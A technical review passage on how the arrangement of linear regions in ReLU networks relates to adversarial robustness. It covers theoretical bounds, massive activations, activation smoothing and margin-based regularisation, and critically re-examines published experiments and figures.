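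In the other direction, a low density limits how many directions a layer stretches by more than a chosen amount, again with correction terms. Patel and Montúfar trained a four-layer network to map 100 random inputs to two correlated outputs. Over six runs, the correlation between density and local rank was 0.85 in the second layer, 0.96 in the third and 0.99 in the fourth. On 1,000 MNIST digits the rank changed less regularly, but it fell at about the same time as the late fall in density and the rise in robust accuracy.

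Low rank doesn't make a network robust, because an attacker needs only one direction in which the output changes quickly. The earlier linear MNIST classifier with weights of +1 and −1 has rank 1 and is still easy to attack.

### Small gradients, if the later layers do not amplify

The bound most relevant to robustness concerns the average length of the output's gradient over the data, which Patel and Montúfar call the total variation, TV. Cut the network after layer l. By the chain rule, the output's gradient is a combination of the gradients of that layer's neurons, weighted by the slope of the remaining layers. If the remaining layers magnify any change by at most a factor Cₗ, their Lipschitz constant, then

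‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ Cₗ × (sum of ‖∇gᵢ(x)‖ over the neurons of layer l).

Adding these inequalities for all L layers and replacing the neurons' gradients with the density gives, after rearrangement,

TV ≤ C/(L × c) × (LC + error).

Here C is the largest of the Cₗ, and c = e^(−η²/2σ²)/(σ√(2π)) for a threshold η that one can choose freely.

A low density therefore implies small gradients only if C is not too large. For example, if the seven-region network's output weight grows tenfold, the density stays the same, but C and the output's gradient both grow tenfold.

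The error term contains a second condition. At (1.5, 0.75) in the same network, no neuron is close to switching, so the density for σ = 0.1 is less than a millionth. But the slope has length 2 and the later layers amplify very little, so the error term, not the density, has to account for the gradient. After division by c, the error term includes the neurons' average squared pre-activations divided by η². For this to be small, η must be well above the typical pre-activation, but c shrinks exponentially as η grows. At η = 5σ, c is about 270,000 times smaller than at η = 0. The bound is informative about the size of the gradients only when pre-activations are comparable to the noise or the density is extremely low.

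### From gradients to adversarial examples

Patel and Montúfar connect TV directly to adversarial examples only for networks with one-dimensional input. Suppose the output at x̄ is above some γ > 0, and the data density is at least q everywhere within ε of x̄. If TV ≤ qγ, no input within ε has the opposite class. For such an input to exist, the output would have to fall by more than γ between x̄ and that input. The absolute slope would then integrate to more than γ over that interval, and since the data density there is at least q, TV would exceed qγ.

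The one-input network f(x) = ReLU(kx + 1) − ReLU(kx − 1) − 1 illustrates this condition. Let the data density be 0.49 from −1.5 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1.5, and 0.02 in the gap between them, and ignore the bias noise. The output at x̄ = 1 is 1, so for ε = 0.5 the condition requires TV below 0.49. With k = 1, the region boundaries lie at ±1 and TV is 0.51, so the condition fails. With k = 10, they lie at ±0.1 and TV is 0.04, so it holds. As before, region migration makes the point's robustness easier to prove but does not increase it.

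The proof also depends on a gap in the data. If the data were spread evenly over one interval, no network that predicts both classes within that interval could meet the condition, because switching between classes would add too much to TV.

The argument no longer works with 784 inputs, because an attacker follows a single line and the network can be steep along that line without noticeably changing the average gradient. Patel and Montúfar also point out that small gradients make it harder for attacks such as PGD to find adversarial examples, but the attacks' difficulty could be gradient masking rather than robustness.

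Their MNIST experiment shows that small gradients aren't necessary either. They trained a fully connected network with four layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 digits. When the initial weights were twice the usual size, density and TV fell late in training while robust accuracy rose. When the initial weights were the usual size, density again fell and robust accuracy again rose, but TV spiked. Something other than smaller gradients must have made that network more robust, possibly margins that grew faster than the gradients.

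Patel and Montúfar attribute the spike to greater amplification in the later layers, which is consistent with their bound. They estimate the amplification from the product of the weight matrices without the ReLU masks. This estimate can be too low because contributions that cancel when all neurons are on may not cancel when some are off. In the one-input network, the product of the weights is k − k = 0, but the slope between the two region boundaries is k.

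### A proposed reason for the late fall

Patel and Montúfar use the size of the weights to explain why density should fall. Each neuron's gradient is a product of masked weight matrices, so small weights imply small gradients and a low density. The resulting upper bound on density in a network with L layers grows with the Lth power of the weights' overall size.

This version of the bound uses the representation cost of a function, which is the smallest overall weight size that any network of the given architecture needs to compute it. The bound can be relied on only for a network that has those smallest weights, because rescaling a neuron's weights can change the density without changing the function.

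The proposed explanation for the timing comes from an account of grokking that Lyu and colleagues published in 2024. Training with weight decay starts in the lazy regime, where the weights stay close to their initial values. Much later, it enters a regime in which it looks for the smallest weights that still classify every example with a margin of at least 1:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i,

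where yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1. For the lazy phase, Patel and Montúfar prove that in a network with one hidden layer, a small change in the weights causes at most a proportionally small change in density. For the later phase, they use the earlier result that the weights' size settles at a level determined by the strength of weight decay, λ. The upper bound on density is then proportional to log(1/λ), so raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 halves it.

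They present this as a heuristic, because the result of Lyu and colleagues requires smooth networks and ReLU is not smooth at zero. The account also leaves much of what was observed unexplained. Humayun and colleagues found that their neuron count rises before its late fall, whereas in the account the density stays nearly constant and then drops. They used weight decay only in their fully connected MNIST networks, so the late fall on CIFAR-10 happened without it. If a network without weight decay keeps reducing the cross-entropy loss, its weights can grow without limit, and the upper bound rises while the count falls.

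### Conflicting evidence on weight decay

If the explanation is right, stronger weight decay should lower the density near data. It did in Patel and Montúfar's runs, and the late drop in density also appeared to come earlier. A linear fit between the theoretical bound and the density at the end of training accounted for about 70% of the variation between runs.

The results of Humayun and colleagues are less clear. They say in different places that weight decay delays the late fall in their count, removes it, or brings it forward. They also describe the network as a convolutional one trained on CIFAR-10 in the text, but as a fully connected one trained on MNIST in the caption of the plots.

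Part of the conflict disappears if we separate how low the count of boundaries near the data ends up from when it falls. Humayun and colleagues also found that strong weight decay lowers the count's peak and shortens the phase in which it rises. If few boundaries gather near the data, there may be no visible second fall, and the final count can still be low.

Smaller weights also affect the two measures differently. At (2, 1.9) in the seven-region network, halving neuron 2's incoming weights and bias lowers its contribution to the density from 3.4 to 2.5 for σ = 0.1, but doesn't change the neuron count. Weight decay can therefore lower the density without moving any boundaries. This effect doesn't explain why the fall comes earlier in one set of runs and later in the other. Computing both measures on the same runs would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures and how much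 from the training settings.

### Almost linear and still easy to attack

Humayun and colleagues attribute delayed robustness to the network becoming more linear around its training points, but results on random networks show that such linearity can't be enough for robustness. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) studies networks with random normal weights, no biases and a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. It proves that for any fixed non-zero input x with d coordinates, there is very probably a perturbation of length about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, that changes the sign of the output. For 784 inputs, ‖x‖/√d is under 4% of the input's length. An attacker can find the perturbation by following the gradient in small steps.

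The proof tracks which neurons switch as the attack moves away from x. Near x, only about log d of the clearly active neurons in each layer can turn off. The many that stay on keep the gradient from vanishing, so the attack makes steady progress. The output was also small to begin with, so the attack doesn't have to change it much.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to random networks of fixed depth whose layers need not get narrower from one to the next, as long as the narrowest layer isn't extremely narrow compared with the widest. It shows that the gradient barely changes within a fairly large ball around x. In the safe radius m/(s + J), the change in slope J is therefore much smaller than the slope s, so the distance to the decision boundary is close to m/s. This distance is small because, as in a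 random linear function, the direction of the weights is unrelated to that of the input, so the margin m is typically only about s‖x‖/√d.

These networks may have many region boundaries close to x, but crossing them hardly changes the slope, so removing them would make little difference to an attack. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that a random network whose depth grows fast enough with the input dimension computes a nearly constant function. Such a network has no adversarial examples, but it is useless as a classifier.

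Neither theorem conflicts with delayed robustness, because both concern random weights, which describe a network before training. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear in the same way. Daniely and Schacham ran a small experiment on networks trained to distinguish even from odd MNIST digits, with two to eight layers and 100 neurons per hidden layer. They scaled each image to length 28, and gradient descent found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units for most of the 1,000 images tested.

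### Training that puts boundaries on the data

The strongest theoretical objection for trained networks comes from the minimisation problem that Patel and Montúfar use to explain the late fall. Lyu and Li's theory, as completed by later work, shows that once the loss is low enough, idealised gradient descent drives the proportions of the weights towards a solution of that problem's first-order conditions. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove that for some datasets every such solution is easy to attack, even though a robust network exists.

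Their simplest example has d examples in d dimensions, each of length √d and perpendicular to all the others. Half belong to each class. Two networks with one hidden layer classify them all correctly with a margin of exactly 1. Both have one neuron per example, pointing towards it, with an outgoing weight of +1 or −1 according to the class. In one network, neuron j computes ReLU(2xⱼ·x/d − 1), and in the other it computes ReLU(xⱼ·x/d). For d = 784, the two compare as follows:

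| | With bias −1 | With bias 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights and biases | 1,572 | 785 |
| Other neurons' boundaries passing through each example | 0 | 783 |
| Density at each example, σ = 0.1 | practically 0 | 112 |
| Perturbation that changes the class | at least 14 | 2.8 is enough |

The network with smaller weights places every example exactly on the boundaries of all the other neurons. A perturbation can then turn on all 392 neurons of the opposite class slightly, and their combined effect outweighs that of the one neuron that supports the correct class. In this example, boundaries near the data coincide with fragility, as the region account would suggest. But minimising the weights favours putting the boundaries on the data, which is the opposite of what Patel and Montúfar's explanation requires. This doesn't contradict their theorem, because an upper bound that falls with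 the weights doesn't force the density to fall.

The general theorem covers two-layer networks of any width and nearly perpendicular examples of length √d. If there are m examples and each class has a fair share of them, a single perturbation of length about √(d/m) changes the network's classification of every example when it is added to the examples in one class and subtracted from those in the other. The proof splits this perturbation into two steps. After the first, every neuron that counts against the example's class is either on or at its boundary. If the examples are exactly perpendicular, this step has length at most √(m/d), which is less than 1. The second step increases those neurons' outputs until the classification changes. Training of this kind therefore leaves each example close to the boundary of every such neuron that is off.

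The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. With 784 inputs, it covers at most 261 examples if they are exactly perpendicular and fewer otherwise. It extends to larger datasets if the examples with the smallest margin satisfy the conditions. In their experiments, Vardi and colleagues went further and trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points with random labels, until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. Perturbations along a single direction, much shorter than √d, still changed the class of every example near the smallest margin, a group that included at least 92% of the examples. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

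The theorem concerns only training examples, and their random labels give a network no pattern to generalise. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both limitations. Its data form k clusters with normally distributed noise and one label per cluster. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. With slightly more than k training examples, up to logarithmic factors, a two-layer network trained in the same way classifies new data well. But a perturbation much shorter than √d changes the class it assigns to test examples, whereas changing the output of a robust network would take a perturbation of order √d. The shorter perturbation depends only on the data distribution, so it works against any network trained this way.

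This theorem allows far more training examples than dimensions, but it requires a very high input dimension. If the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation 1, no number of clusters can satisfy the theorem's condition in 784 dimensions. Even with noise 28 times smaller, the condition allows only two clusters.

For one-dimensional inputs, the same minimisation problem does lead two-layer networks towards few linear regions, according to a proof by Safran, Vardi and Lee that Frei and colleagues cite. The theory therefore best supports the region account in one dimension, where Patel and Montúfar's result on adversarial examples also holds.

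### Whether these theorems conflict with delayed robustness

The theorems on trained networks describe the network at the end of training, and don't show whether robustness improves during training. A network can become more robust late in training and still be far less robust than the best possible network. In the example with 784 perpendicular inputs, the successful perturbation is about 10% of an input's length. When Fahradyan and colleagues attacked their ResNet18 with AutoAttack, they limited the perturbations to about 0.5% of the length of a CIFAR-10 image with typical pixel values around one half. A network could become resistant to perturbations of the smaller size and still be vulnerable to the larger ones.

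Humayun and colleagues report robustness at much larger radii, which is harder to reconcile with the theorems, but their networks are deeper, they used Adam, and their images don't meet the assumptions. For instance, MNIST digits overlap heavily, and the smallest training set had 1,000 of them. The theorems rule out a general claim that training a ReLU network for long enough always clears boundaries away from the data and makes the network robust, so any explanation of delayed robustness must involve the structure of the data or the network.

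*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) shows that the activation function can greatly affect robustness. In its setting, each class is made up of several subclasses, K in total. The neurons of a shallow ReLU network tend to learn only the average direction of each class, so an ℓ2 perturbation of about 1/√K is enough to change the prediction. With a polynomial version of ReLU, neurons tend to learn the centres of the subclasses, and the network withstands perturbations whose size doesn't shrink as K grows. Shallow networks with the modified activation were also much more robust in experiments on real datasets.

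Suppose two classes each have 100 subclasses, and all 200 subclass centres have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The average direction of a class then has an inner product of only 0.1 with each of its centres. If a network classifies inputs by comparing them with the two average directions, perturbing a centre by 0.07 is enough to produce a tie between the classes, although the centres are 1.41 apart.

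If each centre has its own neuron and the activation is the cube of ReLU, an attacker who spreads a perturbation over many opposing neurons gains very little, because cubing makes small pre-activations tiny. The distance from a centre to the decision boundary is then 0.71, half the distance between centres. Yet each centre lies exactly on the switching boundaries of the other 199 neurons. Those boundaries do little harm because the slope of the cube is zero where a neuron turns on.

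## What happens when the arrangement is changed in a trained network?

Altering a trained network and measuring it again is a more direct test of cause than watching boundaries and robustness change together during training. But ReluSplitter rewrites networks so that they have new boundaries near the data but compute the same function, which leaves robustness unchanged. An alteration that does change the function may change the margin m and the slope s as well as J, the change in slope nearby. The safe radius, m/(s + J), depends on all three.

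This makes two published experiments harder to interpret. Fahradyan and colleagues removed the largest hidden values from trained networks. More boundaries then lay near the data and attacks changed more predictions, but the networks also became less accurate. In *Curvature Tuning* (2025), Hu, Gamba and Balestriero smoothed every ReLU in trained networks and measured higher robust accuracy. But smoothing hardly moves the boundaries, so the gains need another explanation.

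### How one large value clears a layer

Massive activations are a few hidden values, typically fewer than ten, that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Mingjie Sun and colleagues documented them in language models in 2024. Fahradyan and colleagues found them in other networks too, with sizes of about 15,000 in a ResNet18, 6,000 in a small GPT and 2,000 in a vision transformer. In most of these networks they arise in an early layer, and skip connections carry them forward.

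Fahradyan and colleagues claim that massive activations cause region migration, and an example with a single layer illustrates how they could. Suppose a neuron in a layer with inputs u₁ and u₂ has the pre-activation 0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂ − 1. Its weight vector has length 1, so the absolute value of the pre-activation is the distance to the neuron's hyperplane, which is 0.4 at (1, 1) and 59.8 at (100, 1). But a neuron with the pre-activation u₂ − 0.9 does not depend on u₁, so its hyperplane is 0.1 away from both points.

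For a whole layer, let u be the input and u_k its massive value. The proposition has two assumptions, for some number η between 0 and 1:

- The other values of u, taken together as a vector, have a length below η|u_k|.
- Every neuron's weight on the massive value, w_k, is larger in size than η‖w₋ₖ‖, where w₋ₖ contains the neuron's other weights.

Then u is more than δ away from every hyperplane in the layer if, for every neuron,

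|u_k| > (δ‖w‖ + |b|) / (|w_k| − η‖w₋ₖ‖).

The proof assumes the worst case, in which the other values and the bias cancel as much of the massive value's effect as they can. The other values can cancel at most η‖w₋ₖ‖|u_k|, and the bias at most |b|. For the first neuron at (100, 1), with η = 0.02, the formula guarantees a distance of at least 57.4, and the true distance is 59.8.

The second assumption is demanding because every neuron must satisfy it. If a layer has 200 neurons with random normal weights on 200 values, and the massive value is 100 times as large as the length of the vector formed by the other 199, about 22 neurons would still put too little weight on the massive value. Trained weights may satisfy the assumption more often. A massive value can also remove most boundaries even if some neurons violate the assumption, but the guarantee for the layer no longer holds.

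### From one layer to a whole network

The theorem for several layers concerns a fully connected network with skip connections:

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + ReLU(Wₗxₗ₋₁ + bₗ).

ReLU never outputs a negative number, so a positive massive value can't shrink from one layer to the next. But a small ball of perturbed inputs can grow. If no weight matrix stretches a vector by more than a factor α, each layer stretches differences by at most 1 + α. By the time a ball of radius δ reaches layer l, its radius is at most (1 + α)^(l−1)δ, and every hyperplane in that layer has to be farther away than this. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that no boundary cuts the ball if the two assumptions hold in every layer and the massive value in x₀ exceeds

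((1 + α)^(l−1)δ‖w‖ + |b|) / (|w_k| − η‖w₋ₖ‖)

for every neuron in every layer l. The required size therefore grows exponentially with depth. With α = 1, the factor in front of δ is 8 in the fourth layer and 2,048 in the twelfth.

The massive value must already be present in x₀. No pixel of an MNIST image is massive, so x₀ must be the activation vector of a hidden layer where the massive value has already appeared, and δ is a distance in that layer. If the earlier layers can stretch an input change 300-fold, a hidden distance of 60 guarantees a distance of only 0.2 in the input space.

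A large value also doesn't mean much by itself. In a network without normalisation layers, one can multiply everything that neurons add to the kth value by 100 and divide every weight applied to it by 100. The value becomes 100 times larger, but the function and its region boundaries in the input space don't change.

The theorem leaves out attention and normalisation layers. It also can't describe the last few layers of a language model, where massive activations shrink again. Fahradyan and colleagues say they don't know why training produces a few huge values instead of many moderately large ones.

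They do suggest how such values could help a classifier. In their MNIST network, the large values are in the same positions for images of the same class and in different positions for different classes. They conclude that the network sends each class to its own part of the hidden space, with few boundaries inside each part and many between the parts. This matches the slices in which region boundaries gathered around the decision boundary.

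### Removing the large values

To test the claim, Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest activations of three trained models to zero. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen activations. In the table, consistency is the share of predictions the attack leaves unchanged, and the last column is Humayun and colleagues' neuron count.

| Model | Activations zeroed | Accuracy | Consistency | Neuron count |
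|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | none | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
| ViT Tiny | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| ViT Tiny | 4 random | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| Small GPT | none | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| Small GPT | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| Small GPT | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M | none | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

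In all three models, zeroing the largest values raised the count and made predictions easier to change, while zeroing random values had little effect. The Pythia result is based on small numbers. Its percentages are consistent with a test on 512 tokens, which would mean the attack left 34 predictions unchanged before the zeroing and 5 afterwards.

SplineCam drawings of an MNIST network agree with the counts. Setting the dominant value in the last layer's input to zero increased the number of regions on a slice from 3,083 to 4,558, and the boundaries moved back towards the images. Reducing the value to 66% or 33% of its original size had a similar but milder effect.

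This is good evidence that massive activations keep boundaries away from the data in these networks. It is much weaker evidence that the returning boundaries made the predictions fragile, because zeroing the activations also damaged the models. The GPT's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 26.0%. A prediction can be consistent without being correct, but a damaged model may well have smaller margins, which make any prediction easier to change.

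The sizes of the effects don't single out the boundaries as the cause either. The count rose by about 30% in both ViT Tiny and Pythia, but consistency fell by 45% in ViT Tiny and 85% in Pythia. Accuracy fell by 17% and 49% respectively, so the loss of consistency follows the loss of accuracy more closely than it follows the count. Three models are too few to settle the matter, and they were tested with different attacks.

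Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that zeroing massive activations badly degrades language models. But when they replaced each massive activation with its average over many inputs, performance hardly changed. These values therefore seem to act as constants, much like biases. Zeroing removes a constant that later layers depend on, which can disrupt their outputs regardless of where the region boundaries are.

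Layer normalisation could make the damage worse. Suppose a vector of 768 values contains one value of 6,000, and the rest have a standard deviation of about 1. The standard deviation of the whole vector is about 216, so layer normalisation divides any small change in the other values by 216. Without the massive value, it divides by about 1, so perturbations and ordinary differences between inputs both have an effect 216 times larger on the next layer. Learned weights can compensate for the division during training, but they can't adjust to its sudden removal. Removing the massive value could therefore raise the neuron count, lower accuracy and strengthen an attack, even if the count had no influence on robustness.

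The random control doesn't rule this out, because it removes values that are orders of magnitude smaller. A fairer control would change other activations by the same total length. Another option is to reduce the massive values only slightly, so that accuracy doesn't drop, and then compare predictions whose margins are unchanged.

Massive activations also can't be the only cause of region migration. Humayun and colleagues observed it in ordinary fully connected and convolutional networks. When Fahradyan and colleagues trained an eight-layer network without skip connections on MNIST, massive activations appeared in the first layer but faded in later ones.

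Comparing existing language models would be another test, which Fahradyan and colleagues suggest for future work. Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 have massive activations at every token, but LLaMA2 doesn't, according to Mingjie Sun and colleagues. If the explanation is right, LLaMA2 should have more boundaries near its token embeddings than comparable models, and it may be easier to attack there. The comparison would avoid the damage that zeroing does, but the models differ in many other ways.

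### Smoothing every ReLU

Curvature Tuning keeps all the weights of a trained network and replaces each ReLU with

φ(z) = c × z × σ(βz/(1 − β)) + (1 − c) × (1 − β) × ln(1 + exp(z/(1 − β))),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid. The first term is a version of SiLU, a smooth activation that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. The second is a version of softplus, which always lies above ReLU. Hu and colleagues set c to 0.5 and use the same β for the whole network, so there is only one number to choose.

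As β approaches 1, both terms approach ReLU, and so does φ. At β = 0 with c = 0.5, φ becomes z/4 + ½ ln(1 + e^z). Its slope rises gradually from 0.25 to 0.75, so the network remains nonlinear even at β = 0.

φ combines the two terms so that their errors cancel. SiLU is lower than ReLU and softplus is higher, and errors in the same direction would add up over many layers. For β = 0.9 and z = 0.1, the SiLU term is 0.071 without its factor c, and the softplus term is 0.131 without its own factor. Their average is 0.101, close to ReLU's 0.1. The errors cancel least at z = 0, where φ is 0.035 instead of 0.

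### What the gains amount to

Hu and colleagues tested ResNets on images from RobustBench, a public benchmark for defences. They followed its official radii of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, with 1,000 images per test. RobustBench's standard attack is AutoAttack, as *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* notes. These are the ℓ∞ results, averaged over three runs:

| Network | Data | Robust accuracy with ReLU | After smoothing | Relative gain |
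|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 11.17% | 14.93% | 34% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 4.47% | 6.90% | 54% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.00% | 7.00% | undefined |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 10.10% | 12.08% or 14.83% | 20% or 47% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 4.43% | 7.90% | 78% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.30% | 9.30% | 3,000% |
| ResNet-152 | CIFAR-10 | 11.47% | 15.00% | 31% |
| ResNet-152 | CIFAR-100 | 5.40% | 7.70% | 43% |
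| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 0.30% | 13.53% | 4,410% |

(The project page lists 12.08% for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, but the average it gives for that network fits only 14.83%, the figure in the first version of the paper.)

The first version reported average relative gains of 11.76% for ResNet-18 and 348.44% for ResNet-50. The project page now gives 44.01% and 1,032.64%, with 1,494.46% for ResNet-152. Nearly all of this increase comes from the new averages covering only ℓ∞ attacks, while the earlier ones also included ℓ2 attacks and common image corruptions such as noise and fog, where smoothing hardly helped.

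Most of ResNet-50's average relative gain of 1,032.64% comes from one test, ImageNet, where robust accuracy rose from 0.30% to 9.30%. That is a relative gain of 3,000%, which was averaged with gains of 20% and 78% on the other two tests. ResNet-18 seems to benefit far less only because its ImageNet baseline was exactly zero, so the average had to omit that test. In absolute terms, the average gains under ℓ∞ are 4.4 percentage points for ResNet-18, 5.7 for ResNet-50 and 6.4 for ResNet-152.

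The smoothed networks are still very vulnerable. A classifier that gives the same answer for every image gets about 10% on CIFAR-10 under any attack, so 15% is only slightly better. At the same radius, the best published defence in Gomes's comparison did about four times as well.

The baselines are also unusually high. The ResNet-18 here starts at 11.17% on CIFAR-10, where Gomes measured 0%. In ℓ2, the ResNet-50 starts at 55.10%, about six times the figure that Benz and colleagues measured at half the radius. A difference in image size or scaling, or a weaker attack, might explain this.

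The way β was chosen also favours the method. Hu and colleagues tried values from 0.5 upwards in steps of 0.01 and reported the best robust accuracy, apparently on the same images they used to choose β. The best of fifty scores is likely to be somewhat too high. Since β = 1 gives back the original network, the reported result can't be worse than the baseline. In ℓ2, they chose β = 1 in five of nine tests, and no gain exceeded two percentage points. Choosing β on one set of images and testing on another would remove the bias, but the ImageNet gains in ℓ∞ would probably remain, because they are too large to result from picking the best of fifty scores.

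### Moved boundaries, softer bends or a weaker attack

If we define a neuron's boundary as the place where its pre-activation is zero, smoothing doesn't move the boundaries of first-layer neurons, because the weights and inputs of that layer stay the same. Boundaries in later layers shift a little because the outputs of earlier neurons change slightly. Curvature Tuning therefore tests how abruptly the slope changes at boundaries, and provides little information about how far the boundaries are from the data.

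Softer bends could help in principle. At the point (2, 1.9) in the seven-region network, neuron 2 has a pre-activation of 0.1, just above its switching point. With β = 0.9, its activation function has a slope of 0.81 there instead of 1, and a small step across the boundary changes this slope gradually instead of all at once. This makes J smaller for short perturbations. A longer perturbation crosses the whole bend, so the slope changes by almost the same total as before.

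Smoothing helped more at a large radius than at a small one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if softer bends explained the gains. It raised robust accuracy on ImageNet by 7 to 13 percentage points when each pixel value could change by up to 8/255. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the search chose β = 1 for all three networks. Changing every value by 8/255 in a typical ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 12, which is 24 times the smaller radius.

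*Robustness via Curvature Regularization and Vice Versa* (2019) reports a strong connection between robustness and the curvature of the loss as a function of the input. But Sun (2026), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, points out that researchers usually measure the curvature of the loss or the scores, not that of the decision boundary. Even a flat decision boundary can be very close to an image, as in the linear MNIST classifier with weights of +1 and −1. The theorem in *Curvature Tuning* shows that smoothing yields a function with bounded slope and curvature, but it doesn't predict robustness. A ReLU network has no curvature inside a linear region, so smoothing adds some at a typical data point.

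The remaining possibility is that smoothing weakens the attack. In the earlier one-input network, f(x) = ReLU(kx + 1) − ReLU(kx − 1) − 1, PGD gets stuck at x = 1 for k = 2 because the slope there is zero. Replacing both ReLUs with φ for β = 0.9 and c = 0.5 keeps the decision boundary exactly at x = 0, so the network is equally vulnerable at x = 1. But the slope there becomes −0.0009, so PGD moves away from the boundary and fails again. With softplus alone (c = 0), the network is just as vulnerable, but the slope is 0.00009, so PGD moves toward the boundary and succeeds if its radius is above 1.

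AutoAttack's gradient-free component reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Because the original and smoothed networks share all their weights, a simple check is to apply the perturbations that fool the ReLU network to the smoothed one. If these also fool the smoothed network on images that seemed to have become robust, the attack on that network had failed to find them.

*Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024) evaluates such a change more thoroughly. Its method also adds a single parameter without retraining, but sets it in a single pass through observed data rather than by searching for the best robust accuracy. The method starts from adversarially trained networks, which are already substantially robust. The paper reports the best results on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It evaluates the method with AutoAttack, attacks adapted to the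 method, perturbations transferred from other networks and specific tests for gradient masking.

Smooth activations may also work better when the weights can adapt to them. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* used SiLU throughout the adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training often fits attacked training images much better than attacked test images, but in this case the loss on attacked test images stayed low.

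## Does training a network to have larger regions make it more robust?

Training a ReLU network to keep region boundaries away from its data makes its robustness much easier to prove. Whether the network also becomes more robust depends on the dataset, and several methods that don't target regions do as well or better. Training experiments have one advantage over experiments that change a finished network, such as by zeroing its largest activations, because the weights can adapt during training and the change need not damage the model.

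### A penalty on two distances

Croce and colleagues add a penalty to ordinary training, which they call the maximum-margin regulariser (MMR). For a training example x it is

MMR(x) = max(0, 1 − d_B(x)/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D(x)/γ_D).

As before, d_B is the distance to the edge of x's region, and d_D is the distance to the decision boundary of the region's affine map. Here, though, d_D is negative if the network misclassifies x. The constants γ_B and γ_D are target distances. An example farther from a boundary than the target adds nothing to the corresponding term, so training concentrates on examples that are too close.

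In the seven-region network, the point (2, 1.9) has ℓ2 distances d_B = 0.07 and d_D = 0.75 if "positive" is the correct class. With both targets set to 1, the penalty is 0.93 + 0.25 = 1.18. If "negative" is correct, d_D becomes −0.75 and the second term rises to 1.75.

The second term is not enough on its own, even though only the decision boundary matters for robustness. At (0.9, 0.5) it is zero because d_D is infinite, although the class changes only 0.35 away. A network could make this term zero by placing each example in a tiny flat region. The first term is 0.9 at (0.9, 0.5), so it discourages that.

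Moving only the nearest boundary at each step would make training slow. Croce and colleagues therefore average each term over several of the nearest boundaries, using fewer as training proceeds. The full objective is the cross-entropy loss plus λ times this averaged penalty.

### Robust and provably robust

The table gives results for an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. Robust error is the share of images that the network misclassifies before or after the worst allowed perturbation. Attacks give a lower bound on it, and verifiers give an upper bound.

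| Training | Ordinary error | Robust error, at least | Robust error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.44% | 93.0% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 0.92% | 10.0% | 99.0% |
| MMR | 2.11% | 22.5% | 24.9% |
| MMR and adversarial | 2.04% | 14.0% | 14.1% |
| Convex relaxation | 3.19% | 10.9% | 10.9% |

Training with MMR made the network provably far more robust than plain training did, with a robust error of at most 24.9% compared with at least 93.0%. The comparison with adversarial training is less clear. Attacks on the adversarially trained network succeeded on only 10% of images, fewer than with MMR, but the verifiers could certify just 1%, so its true robust error could be anywhere between 10% and 99%.

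*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes true adversarial accuracy from provable adversarial accuracy. True adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that no allowed perturbation can cause the network to misclassify. Provable adversarial accuracy is the share that a verifier can prove robust within a time limit. Only provable accuracy depends on the verifier and on how the network is built, so it can rise while true accuracy stays the same or falls.

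Verification times show how much MMR helps with the second quantity. Croce and colleagues ran a mixed-integer solver on 1,000 MNIST images, with a limit of two minutes per image. For a plainly trained convolutional network, the solver took almost 2,000 minutes, so it ran out of time on nearly every image. For networks trained with MMR, it took between 35 and 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3% of the images. Results improved as λ rose to 2, but at λ = 3 the network was less robust and verification was slower.

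The last row of the table is a reason not to attribute too much to region size. Convex-relaxation training, a method by Wong and Kolter, minimises an upper bound on the worst loss within the allowed radius. It has no explicit region term, yet it gave the lowest proved error in this comparison, but also the highest ordinary error. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 2/255, it also had a lower proved error than MMR combined with adversarial training (48.0% against 54.2%), but a higher ordinary error (38.9% against 35.4%).

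### What the region term adds

MMR penalises two distances, so its success doesn't show that larger regions caused it. Croce and colleagues therefore trained a second set of networks with only the decision-boundary term, and compared models with similar ordinary error. The "proved" columns give the average ℓ2 radius that a verifier guarantees, and the "attack" columns give the average length of the perturbations that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed.

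| Data | Hidden layers | Proved, one term | Proved, both terms | Attack, one term | Attack, both terms |
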